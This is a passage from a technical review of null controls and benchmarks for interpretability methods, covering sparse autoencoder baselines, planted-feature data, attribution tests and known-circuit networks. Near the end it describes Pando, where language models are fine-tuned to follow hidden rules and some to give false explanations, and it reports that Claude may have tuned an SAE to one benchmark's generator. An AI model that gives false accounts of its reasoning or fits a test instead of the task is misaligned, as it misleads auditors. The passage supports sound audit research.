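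The table gives results for one common SAE design on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as the topic of a news story, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

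| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, which overstates their results. They compared the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per test. The baselines still come close. On probing, the frozen decoder beat guessing by 0.192 and the trained SAE beat it by 0.221, so random directions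 were enough for 87 per cent of the improvement. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will predict a given concept by luck.

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, with an automated interpretability score of 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAE, but it is also the least random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a strong alignment in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start will almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature, but the SAE may not need to get that close. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.691 and the editing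 score to 0.681. Even then, a direction could reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point.

One failed run gives a more useful baseline. On Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, so it had captured nothing. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, and an SAE that changes nothing can do very well on the second part. On this model, an SAE that does not work can therefore be expected to have an editing score of about 0.5.

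An SAE at an early stage of its own training is another possible control. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracked common measures through training and found that two of them fell when applied to 500 features at once. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Only seven of 34 measures could confidently distinguish differences between four similar SAE variants from chance variation between training runs and checkpoints, and four of those seven measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed its input. Good reconstruction does not show that the SAE has learned the right features. Researchers can check that directly only on artificial activations with planted features.

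Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Their baselines test whether a score depends on the directions or activation patterns that the SAE learned. All the activations come from a fully trained language model, so the baselines do not test whether that model learned anything.

### Which zero a control provides

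A random network is a true zero for what a network has learned because it is untrained, but a probe can still read information from its activations. The controls below remove different things, so a finding can pass one and fail another.

| Null control | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any real link between texts and labels | Could the probe have scored this well on meaningless labels? |
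| Fresh noise for every token | Any consistent link between words and activations | Does the method report features when the input has no structure? |
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Did training add to what an untrained network passes on? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Learned processing after the word lookup | Was the finding already in the embeddings? |
| One reinitialised block | What that block learned | Does the finding depend on that block? |
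| Partly trained checkpoint | The later part of training | Had the finding already appeared by then? |
| Random rotation of activations | The role of individual neurons | Is the finding about particular neurons? |

Shuffled labels give an exact zero, but they only test whether activations predict the real labels better than shuffled ones. The random BERT would pass this test. A partly trained checkpoint can serve as a comparison but not as a zero, because the network may have learned the concept early. If a finding is the same in the middle of training as at the end, that does not show the finding is false.

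Some controls cannot test some claims. For example, a control might rotate all the activations together, which keeps every distance between them. If a probe computes w·x from an activation x, then after a rotation Q the probe Qw computes (Qw)·(Qx), which is the same number. Linear probes can therefore do as well on the rotated activations as on the original ones, however much the network has learned. This control can still test a claim that a single neuron detects a concept, because a rotation mixes the neurons.

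"Random weights" can refer to several different controls. In Heap and colleagues' tests, networks with redrawn weights resembled trained networks more closely than networks with Pythia's actual starting weights did, probably because the redrawn weights kept the trained scale. A researcher who used only the starting weights might mistake a difference in scale for something the network learned. Matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix rules out scale as the explanation.

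Beating a random network also does not show that the trained network uses what the probe finds. To show that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes, and the results can still fit several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing B leaves the output unchanged, so A looks like the whole mechanism, but removing A makes B look like the whole mechanism. Comparing the network with random ones would not distinguish between these explanations, but setting A to 1 while the input is 0 would. The output becomes 1, whereas it would stay 0 if B were the whole mechanism.

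### Inputs that help without being informative

A definition of zero is harder to agree on for *feature attribution* methods, which score how much each part of an input matters to a network's output. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built 64-by-64-pixel test images in which the right answer depends only on Tetris-like shapes made of four blocks. In the simplest task, a network has to tell a T near one corner from an L near the opposite corner. The researchers count importance assigned to the shapes' pixels as correct and importance assigned to the background as false.

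In one version of the images, every background pixel is independent noise. In another, the noise is blurred, so nearby pixels have similar values. A blurred background pixel still contains no information about the shape by itself, but the network can use it to estimate the noise on neighbouring pixels of the shape and subtract that noise to make the shape clearer. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*.

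*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs. The first, x₁ = z + η, is the answer z, which is either +1 or −1, plus noise η. The second, x₂ = η, is the same noise alone. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ always gets the answer right, even though x₂ by itself is useless for predicting it.

Whether x₂ matters depends on the estimand, so two methods can disagree about it and both calculate their own quantity correctly. x₂ has exactly zero association with the answer, but raising it by one unit lowers the model's output by one, an effect as large as that of x₁. The common method *permutation importance* shuffles one input between cases and measures how much worse the model gets. Shuffling x₂ raises the model's mean squared error from zero to twice the variance of the noise, so this method rates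 x₂ as important. A method based on the covariance between each input and the output gives x₂ a score of zero, because the output is z, which is unrelated to the noise.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that assigning importance to a suppressor is an error for most purposes. They imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A doctor who sees a high score for age may infer that the disease is related to age, or may distrust a model that is working well. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a method should give an input a nonzero score only if the input is statistically associated with the answer.

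They also question whether the model uses the suppressor at all. In the two-input example, if the noise rises by one unit, x₁ and x₂ both rise by one and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone changes x₂ without changing x₁. Likewise, when a patient grows older, age and normal blood pressure rise together, and the model's corrected prediction need not change. The prediction does change if a clerk enters the wrong age.

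An auditor may care about the clerk's case, though. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses age would want to know that changing the age field changes the decision, whatever the field's statistical purpose. For this auditor, the score for x₂ is a correct finding, and a method that returns zero has missed it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They compared two versions of *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

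According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the "true to the model" version breaks the correlations between inputs and credits only inputs that the model uses, while the "true to the data" version keeps the correlations and so can also credit an input that the model doesn't use. The "true to the data" version does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues' criterion either. In the two-input example, someone who already knows x₁ can still predict the output better by learning x₂, and x₂ gets credit for the improvement.

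The auditor's side seems stronger for audits of what a network does, and this affects how to read the XAI-TRIS results. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of network and found that blurred backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. Some of that drop may occur because methods wrongly credit the background, but some may occur because the networks did use the background to cancel noise. The answer key comes from the images, so it cannot distinguish the two. The unblurred backgrounds are a cleaner test because they contain no suppressors and an ideal network would ignore them. Crediting them is therefore wrong under either definition, unless training left the network with some weight on the noise.

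Clark and colleagues also scored four methods that don't use the network, including a filter that marks edges in an image. On blurred backgrounds, the edge filter outscored nearly all the attribution methods in two of the four tasks, though the researchers caution that the shapes stood out unusually clearly in one of them, where they moved and rotated. An edge filter has no information about what any network uses, so a high score on XAI-TRIS can only show that a method found the shape.

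It is not known how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) suggests that this may vary considerably between fields, and recommends simulations that resemble each field's data. Such simulations can show whether an input is related to the answer, but to score a claim about what a network uses, a researcher needs to know how that network computes its output.

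## Can data with planted features measure the error of sparse autoencoders?

Training an SAE on a random network shows what features the SAE produces when the network has learned nothing, but not how many real features an SAE misses or distorts. To measure that, researchers can replace the network with a program that makes each activation by adding up chosen directions and records which ones it used.

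Many SAE papers include a small test of this kind, often with fewer than ten features and with settings that no other paper uses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard version with 16,384 features. An SAE trains on the artificial activations as it would on a language model's, without access to the planted directions. Researchers then compare what it learned with the record of what was planted.

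### How the program makes an activation

The planted directions are random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. There are more than 768 of them, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other, and some must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

For each activation, the program first decides which features fire. Feature i has a firing probability pᵢ, which ranges from 0.4 for the commonest feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. The program draws a number gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and compares it with a threshold:

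zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), otherwise 0

zᵢ = 1 means the feature fires, and Φ⁻¹ gives the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability pᵢ. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest.

The program builds each gᵢ partly from 25 random numbers that all the features share, so features that weight these numbers similarly tend to fire together. At the standard settings, the correlation between two of the gᵢ is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative, but this is enough to matter for rare features. Two features that each fire 1 per cent of the time, and whose gᵢ have a correlation of 0.05, fire together about 1.4 times as often as they would if they were independent.

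The program then applies parent-child rules to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature for "golden retriever" might sit below "dog", which sits below "animal". A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. These rules would make children rarer than intended, so the program raises their probabilities beforehand. If a child should fire in 2 per cent of activations and its parent fires in 10 per cent, the program draws the child with a probability of 20 per cent, plus a little more to make up for the times a sibling fires instead.

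Finally, each firing feature gets a size cᵢ, usually between 4 and 5, and a child's size rises and falls with its parent's. The activation is the sum

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed offset. About 34 features fire at once on average.

The program adds no other noise, but superposition has a similar effect. A simple detector might project the activation onto one feature's direction, which gives about 4.5 when the feature is present. The projection also includes a small contribution from every other active feature, and for random directions the sum of these contributions has a standard deviation of about 4.5 × √(34/768), or 0.95. For a feature that fires once in 2,000 activations, even a small false alarm rate would produce more false alarms than real firings.

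### Two measures of recovery

Each unit of an SAE, called a *latent*, has a direction and is active on some inputs. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how well the directions match. A program pairs latents with planted features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and computes

MCC = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

over the n pairs, where wⱼ is a latent's direction, also of length one. A perfect match gives 1. Random directions would score about 0.15 rather than zero, because among 16,384 features there is always one that happens to be fairly close.

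Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The MCC then averages over only 4,096 pairs, so an SAE could score 1 with no latent for the other 12,288 planted features. The MCC therefore measures how accurate the directions an SAE found are, not what share of the planted features it found.

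The other measure, *F1*, reflects whether a latent is active when its feature fires and inactive otherwise. Suppose a feature fires in 100 activations and its closest latent is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or 0.82. The benchmark reports the average F1 over all latents.

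### Two features and one latent

An SAE can get a direction wrong even with unlimited data, as a small example shows. Suppose two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each have length one, and f₂ fires in half of the cases where f₁ does and never alone. The activation is then f₁ in half of these cases and f₁ + f₂ in the other half. An SAE with a single latent and no bias term has to reconstruct both activations.

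If the latent points in direction w, its best reconstruction of an activation x is the projection of x onto w, and the squared error is |x|² − (w·x)². Training therefore favours the direction with the largest average (w·x)². For a direction at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, this average is

½cos²θ + ½(cos θ + sin θ)²

It is largest when tan 2θ = 2, so θ is about 32 degrees and the latent has a cosine of 0.85 with f₁. The average squared error is then 0.19, compared with 0.50 for a latent that points exactly along f₁. The SAE reconstructs the data better by learning a mixture of the two features, and more data would only bring it closer to that mixture.

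The mixed latent is still active exactly when f₁ fires, so its F1 score for that feature is 1. An SAE can therefore detect a feature perfectly with a latent that has the wrong direction. An auditor could safely use this latent to detect f₁, but removing its direction from the model would also remove part of f₂.

If the two features never fire together, the average becomes p₁cos²θ + p₂sin²θ, where p₁ and p₂ are their firing rates. If f₁ fires more often, this is largest at θ = 0, so the latent aligns exactly with f₁ and does not capture f₂. Most SAEs have a bias, a fixed vector that they add to every reconstruction. This bias would contain a little of f₂, which the latent would then have to subtract whenever f₁ fires.

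The mixing comes from having too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained SAEs with two latents on pairs of features, one pair that tended to fire together and one that tended not to, and they recovered every feature perfectly. But an SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong features. In the example where f₂ never fires alone, latents along f₁ and f₁ + f₂ can reconstruct every activation with only one latent active. Latents along the true features must both be active whenever both features fire, so pressure to use few latents favours the wrong pair. The latent for f₁ is then inactive half the time that f₁ is present, a fault known as *feature absorption*.

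### What trained SAEs recover

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 15 to 45 latents active at a time. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that the first 128 must give a usable reconstruction on their own, recovered features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features had a mean F1 of 0.974. SAEs do not get these labels, but the probes' success shows that a linear method could read nearly all of this information from the activations.

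*Matching Pursuit* SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed the activations best of all the designs but had poor MCC and F1. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 to increase the overlap between features. The other designs then reconstructed the data less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better while recovering the features worse. When feature directions overlap more, many different sets of latents can add up to nearly the same activation, and a flexible search will find one that fits whether or not it contains the right features.

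Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. Reconstruction generally improved and F1 fell slightly, as expected from the two-feature case. When the sizes of feature firings varied more, MCC rose but F1 fell for every design, because large firings make a direction easier to learn while small ones are hard to tell from overlap noise. Matryoshka SAEs still recovered features best and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best when the family trees were deeper or the features rarer.

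Several of these patterns also appear in SAEs trained on language models. There, Matryoshka SAEs do well on standard tests despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. SAEs do worse than supervised probes. Allowing more active latents raises recall but lowers precision, and two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform almost equally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on their data carry over to language models. It is some evidence, but researchers already knew all of these patterns when the benchmark came out, so reproducing them did not test a prediction. The patterns also concern which design does better, and a generator could rank the designs correctly while giving the wrong size for every error.

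Even how the designs rank depends on the settings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used the same generator but did not scale a child's size with its parent's. With 768 dimensions, Matching Pursuit had a slightly lower MCC than Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. With 256 dimensions, it had the highest of the four, at 0.68 against 0.49 to 0.56 for the others. Its recovery got worse as features overlapped more, but the others' collapsed. A flexible search is therefore not always the method most affected by superposition.

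The best F1 also soon rose. In *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin gave the benchmark to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which ran experiments in a loop with occasional suggestions. Within about two days, it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was an encoder that revises its first estimate of which latents should be active, based on a method from a 2010 paper. Another researcher who had tried the same approach reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different change, higher than that of the supervised probes.

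Chanin also estimated how high the MCC could go by training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true activity of the features. It reached only about 0.87, so the original 0.78 was closer to the practical limit than it looked. Most of the gap between 0.87 and 1 comes from using squared error to train an SAE with too few latents. The same effect produced the cosine of 0.85 in the two-feature case, where a perfect encoder would not have helped either.

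Chanin suspects that Claude partly adapted the SAE to this generator. Tests on language models were inconclusive, and the new encoder appeared to break on those models at the setting that worked best on the artificial data. Once someone tunes an SAE against a generator, its score on that generator's data no longer measures its error independently. New samples from the same generator would not solve this, because the directions and firing rates stay the same, so Chanin planned a set of generators with different properties.

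### Testing the benchmarks with a perfect SAE

Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, using five designs at seven levels of activity each. A score that measures quality should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as their MCC or F1. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, made by copying the 4,096 most frequent planted directions into the decoder and supplying their exact activity. Its MCC and F1 are both 1 by construction.

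*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) failed this test. SCR measures whether an SAE can remove an unwanted association from a probe. In a language model, the association might be between profession and gender, if all the doctors in the training examples are men. On the artificial data, the probe is trained on cases where a target feature and a spurious feature are either both present or both absent. SCR then switches off the latents most associated with the spurious feature and measures how much the probe improves at detecting the target alone. With the usual setting of ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

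A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose the biased probe gives each of the two features one point. It predicts "target present" when the total is above one, halfway between the two cases it trained on, and guesses at random when the total is exactly one. On equal numbers of cases with both features, only the target, only the spurious feature and neither, it is right 75 per cent of the time. If an SAE removes the spurious feature completely, every case with the target has exactly one point, and accuracy stays at 75 per cent. If an SAE removes half of the spurious signal, cases with both features have 1.5 points and cases with only the spurious feature have 0.5, so accuracy rises to 87.5 per cent. A metric like this can therefore give a higher score to an SAE that removes only part of a feature than to one that removes all of it. Real probes will not weight the features so evenly,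 so this may not account for the whole result.

The table shows how well each score's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of +1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation and −1 a reversed order. *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a feature. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe's performance drops more than that of related probes.

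| Score | Latents used | Correlation on features the SAE should have learned | Correlation on negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | +0.76 | +0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 100 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | none |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | none |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | none |

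The *negative-control* tasks test features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which the SAEs are unlikely to have learned, so better SAEs should have no advantage on them. Sparse probing came fairly close to showing no advantage, but TPP scores tracked SAE quality better on the controls than on the features the SAEs should have learned. SCR had no negative controls because it needs many cases in which two features fire together, and the rarer features seldom do.

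These controls are less certain than the planted features. The audit assumes that each SAE learned roughly the most frequent features. Even if it did, many of the features it did not learn have a parent that it did, and the parent's activity partly predicts the child's. In two variants of the generator, where features fired more often or varied more in size, the correlation for sparse probing on single-feature controls rose to about +0.7. A high correlation on a control can therefore mean that an SAE legitimately carries information about a feature for which it has no latent.

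Sparse probing also has trouble telling good SAEs apart. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can score high on this test even when its directions differ considerably from the true ones.

Chanin tested whether the scores could detect a deliberate fault by shuffling the decoder directions of an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because both depend only on when latents are active. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and the score on RAVEL, a test of editing single facts, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The audit recommends sparse probing and advises against SCR, but SCR detected a fault here that sparse probing could not.

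### How far SCR changed between generators

The audit also repeated the tests on three variants of the generator. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.90 when feature sizes varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin argues that the change from +0.90 to −0.10 is too large to attribute to the choice of test tasks.

That may be true of the tasks, but each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. With five SAEs, the rank correlation between two unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 by chance. A true correlation of about +0.65, as on the original data, could easily give +0.90 in one sample of five and −0.10 in another. Sparse probing varied just as much across the same three variants, from +1.00 to 0.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to how MCC changes with the number of active latents in that variant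 rather than to a fault in the score, but a similar explanation might apply to SCR.

The stronger evidence against SCR is its low score for the perfect SAE and the correlation of −0.64 found with 500 latents, which comes from 35 SAEs and three sets of tasks. SCR and TPP are also the two scores that fell during the training of SAEs on a real language model. The variants still show why it is useful to have more than one generator, since we could not have seen from a single set of artificial data that the correlations might depend on its settings.

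### Is failure on planted features a bad sign for language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is a best case for SAEs because every planted feature is a single fixed direction, as SAEs assume, whereas some concepts in a language model may have a more complicated form. If SAEs fail even when their main assumption is true, there is little reason to expect them to succeed on real models. The researchers also use the result against a common excuse for SAEs that do badly on language models, that the models' features are not really directions, because this cannot explain failures on data where the features are directions.

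For the argument to work, the artificial data must be at least as easy as real activations in every way that matters. Their linear features make them easier, but they may be harder in other ways. By the paper's estimate, a feature in the artificial data overlaps with its closest neighbour about as much as it would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B with a billion features, and considerably more than in a large modern model with trillions. Nobody knows the right settings for correlation, family trees or the number of features, because choosing them would require the knowledge about language models that SAEs are supposed to provide.

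The overlap does not seem to explain the failures. When Vafaii and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions to 1,536, which reduces the overlap, none of the standard designs had an MCC above 0.75. But an artificial test can be made too hard. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. If the features are equally large, the overlap noise is about 45 per cent of a feature's size, compared with about 21 per cent in SynthSAEBench. Three SAE designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of two versions of the data, so the other three designs missed features in that version that could be recovered.

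The small number of latents is a more serious objection, because it forces some mixing even in a perfectly trained SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but consider it part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for language models have the same limitation. Vafaii and colleagues tested how much the limitation matters by training SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature. The revised training in the last column revives or protects latents that would otherwise stop activating, and changes how many are active at once.

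| SAE design | MCC with 4,096 latents | MCC with 16,384 latents | MCC with 16,384 latents and revised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.81 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.90 | not tested |

With 16,384 latents, an SAE has to match every feature, including the rarest, so the tasks in the columns differ in difficulty. Still, having too few latents cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the designs did worse when they had enough. About half of the JumpReLU latents never became active. Revised training greatly improved the JumpReLU SAEs' recovery on data from the same generator.

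BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, did best. It repeatedly adjusts which latents are active, so that when one latent accounts for part of an activation, overlapping latents become less active. Its learning rule also keeps rare features from being learned much more slowly than common ones. BeFOND's average F1 was 0.97 over all the planted features and 0.95 over the rarest quarter. Training it takes about 12 to 14 times as long as training a BatchTopK SAE.

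These results support the claim that design and training caused much of the SAEs' failure on the artificial data. A standard SAE that does badly on SynthSAEBench may well do badly on a language model, but its failure does not show that SAEs in general will, because a better one recovers most of the planted features. The results also do not show that language models represent all their concepts as directions. SAEs could fail on language models both because they are poorly trained and because some features are not directions.

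Success on planted features is weaker evidence, because a method can depend on the assumptions that make the data easy. Claude's new encoder illustrates this risk. BeFOND is more encouraging because it also improved results on Gemma-2-2B. At the largest size tested, its RAVEL score was 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best standard design trained on the same amount of data. Its accuracy at detecting concepts from a single latent was 0.789, compared with 0.774. The audit had found both tests fairly repeatable, but there is no list of a language model's true features to check the directions themselves against.

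SynthSAEBench also cannot test automated interpretability scores or RAVEL, because its activations come with no text to describe and no network whose output depends on the planted features.

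## Do networks trained to follow a known rule give a fair test?

To test claims about how a network reaches its output, researchers need a whole network whose computation they already know. They can write its weights directly, train it to match a known circuit part by part, or fine-tune a language model to follow a rule. Here too, the more realistic the network is, the less certain researchers can be about what it computes.

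### From a microprocessor to compiled networks

Neuroscientists have no known-correct account of the brain against which to check their methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Its workings were known because engineers had designed it, and another team had reconstructed all 3,510 transistors well enough for a simulator to run video games.

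One of these methods was the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but the results might suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". Although the measurements were correct, the researchers could tell that this obvious interpretation was wrong only because they knew how the chip works.

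In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with layers that process each position separately. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An early layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention layer then averages the marks up to that position. For the letters x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

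The compiler stores each intermediate result in its own directions, so anyone can look up where it is. This makes the mechanism known by construction, but it also makes the network unlike a trained one, since most of the weights are zero and no features overlap. A method could do well on such a network because of this separation, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

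### Training a network to match a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept Tracr's programs but trained new networks to run them. They wanted weights that were more ordinary than Tracr's but had the same *circuit*, the set of components that carry out the computation.

Their training uses *interchange interventions*. Suppose a program adds three numbers by calculating a + b and then adding c. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 it outputs 6. For 4, 5, 6 the intermediate sum is 9, and inserting that 9 into the first calculation should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers assign a component of the network to the intermediate sum, replace its activations on the first input with those from the second, and penalise the network if it does not output 12. An earlier version of this training included only this step, and components outside the circuit still affected the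 output. The strict version also swaps the activations of those components and penalises any change from 6.

InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of which run Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main ones until every swap on the validation data gave the right output. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

The known circuits are a good but imperfect answer key. When the researchers replaced a component's activations with their average, the output changed only if the component was in the circuit. When they set the activations to zero, some components outside the circuit also affected the output. They accept that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The two tests may differ because strict training allows a component outside the circuit to add a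 constant amount to the output, which zeroing would remove but averaging would not.

The training may also have put some methods at a disadvantage. Several methods for finding circuits use *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. The gradients were very small in the InterpBench networks, possibly because training continued until every swap was right. Two gradient methods did worse than ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, but a third that averages gradients over several steps did about as well. A method that failed because of the small gradients could still work on large language models, although Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these networks will not.

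Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents the correct circuits of 84 of these networks and asked them to explain all 163 components. The best agent chose the right role from five options for 79 per cent of components, and a different agent described the overall task correctly for 83 per cent of networks. Real circuits with published explanations are a poorer test, because an agent may have memorised the answers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more networks, so that a program can learn from some circuits how to locate others. It notes that there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

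### Handmade and trained versions of one rule

Comparing a handmade network with one trained on the same rule shows directly what training changes. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for feature attribution methods. Each of its handmade networks isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one input cancelling the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.

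On the cancellation rule, integrated gradients, a popular method, had an error of 0.175 on the handmade networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation drives the handmade networks' gradients to zero, while the trained networks spread the calculation over many neurons. On a rule where one input sets the weight of another, its error was zero on the handmade networks and 0.084 on the trained ones. The trained networks had learned that rule only approximately, so part of the 0.084 may arise because the method correctly described the slightly different function they had learned.

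Tests on handmade networks can also reveal faults that are hard to detect on trained ones. In one test, some inputs had no effect on the answer, so a method called DeepLIFT should have given them no importance. Its average error was 62.9 on the handmade networks but only 0.002 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues traced the fault to a discrepancy between DeepLIFT's original design and its implementation in Captum, a popular software library. When they followed the original design, the error on the handmade networks fell to zero.

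### The elicitation confounder

Most of these networks are small and do only one thing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned to follow hidden rules. Each fine-tuned model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. The input has ten fields, five binary and five numeric. The rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A model with a three-field rule might report a violation only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

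Some models learned only to answer yes or no. Others learned to add a truthful reason, and the rest learned to add a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real tree. There are 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of decision, tree depth and type of explanation. Each learned from 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95 per cent of new cases written in a format it had not seen in training.

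They varied the explanations because a successful audit does not show that the interpretability tool was necessary. The model might have described its rule if the auditor had simply asked. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder* and argue that it affects collections of planted behaviours such as AuditBench, where auditors can question the model without limit.

They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what an auditor already has from that input, the example answers and the model's explanation. For the best possible predictor, the tool can raise accuracy by at most

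√(I/2)

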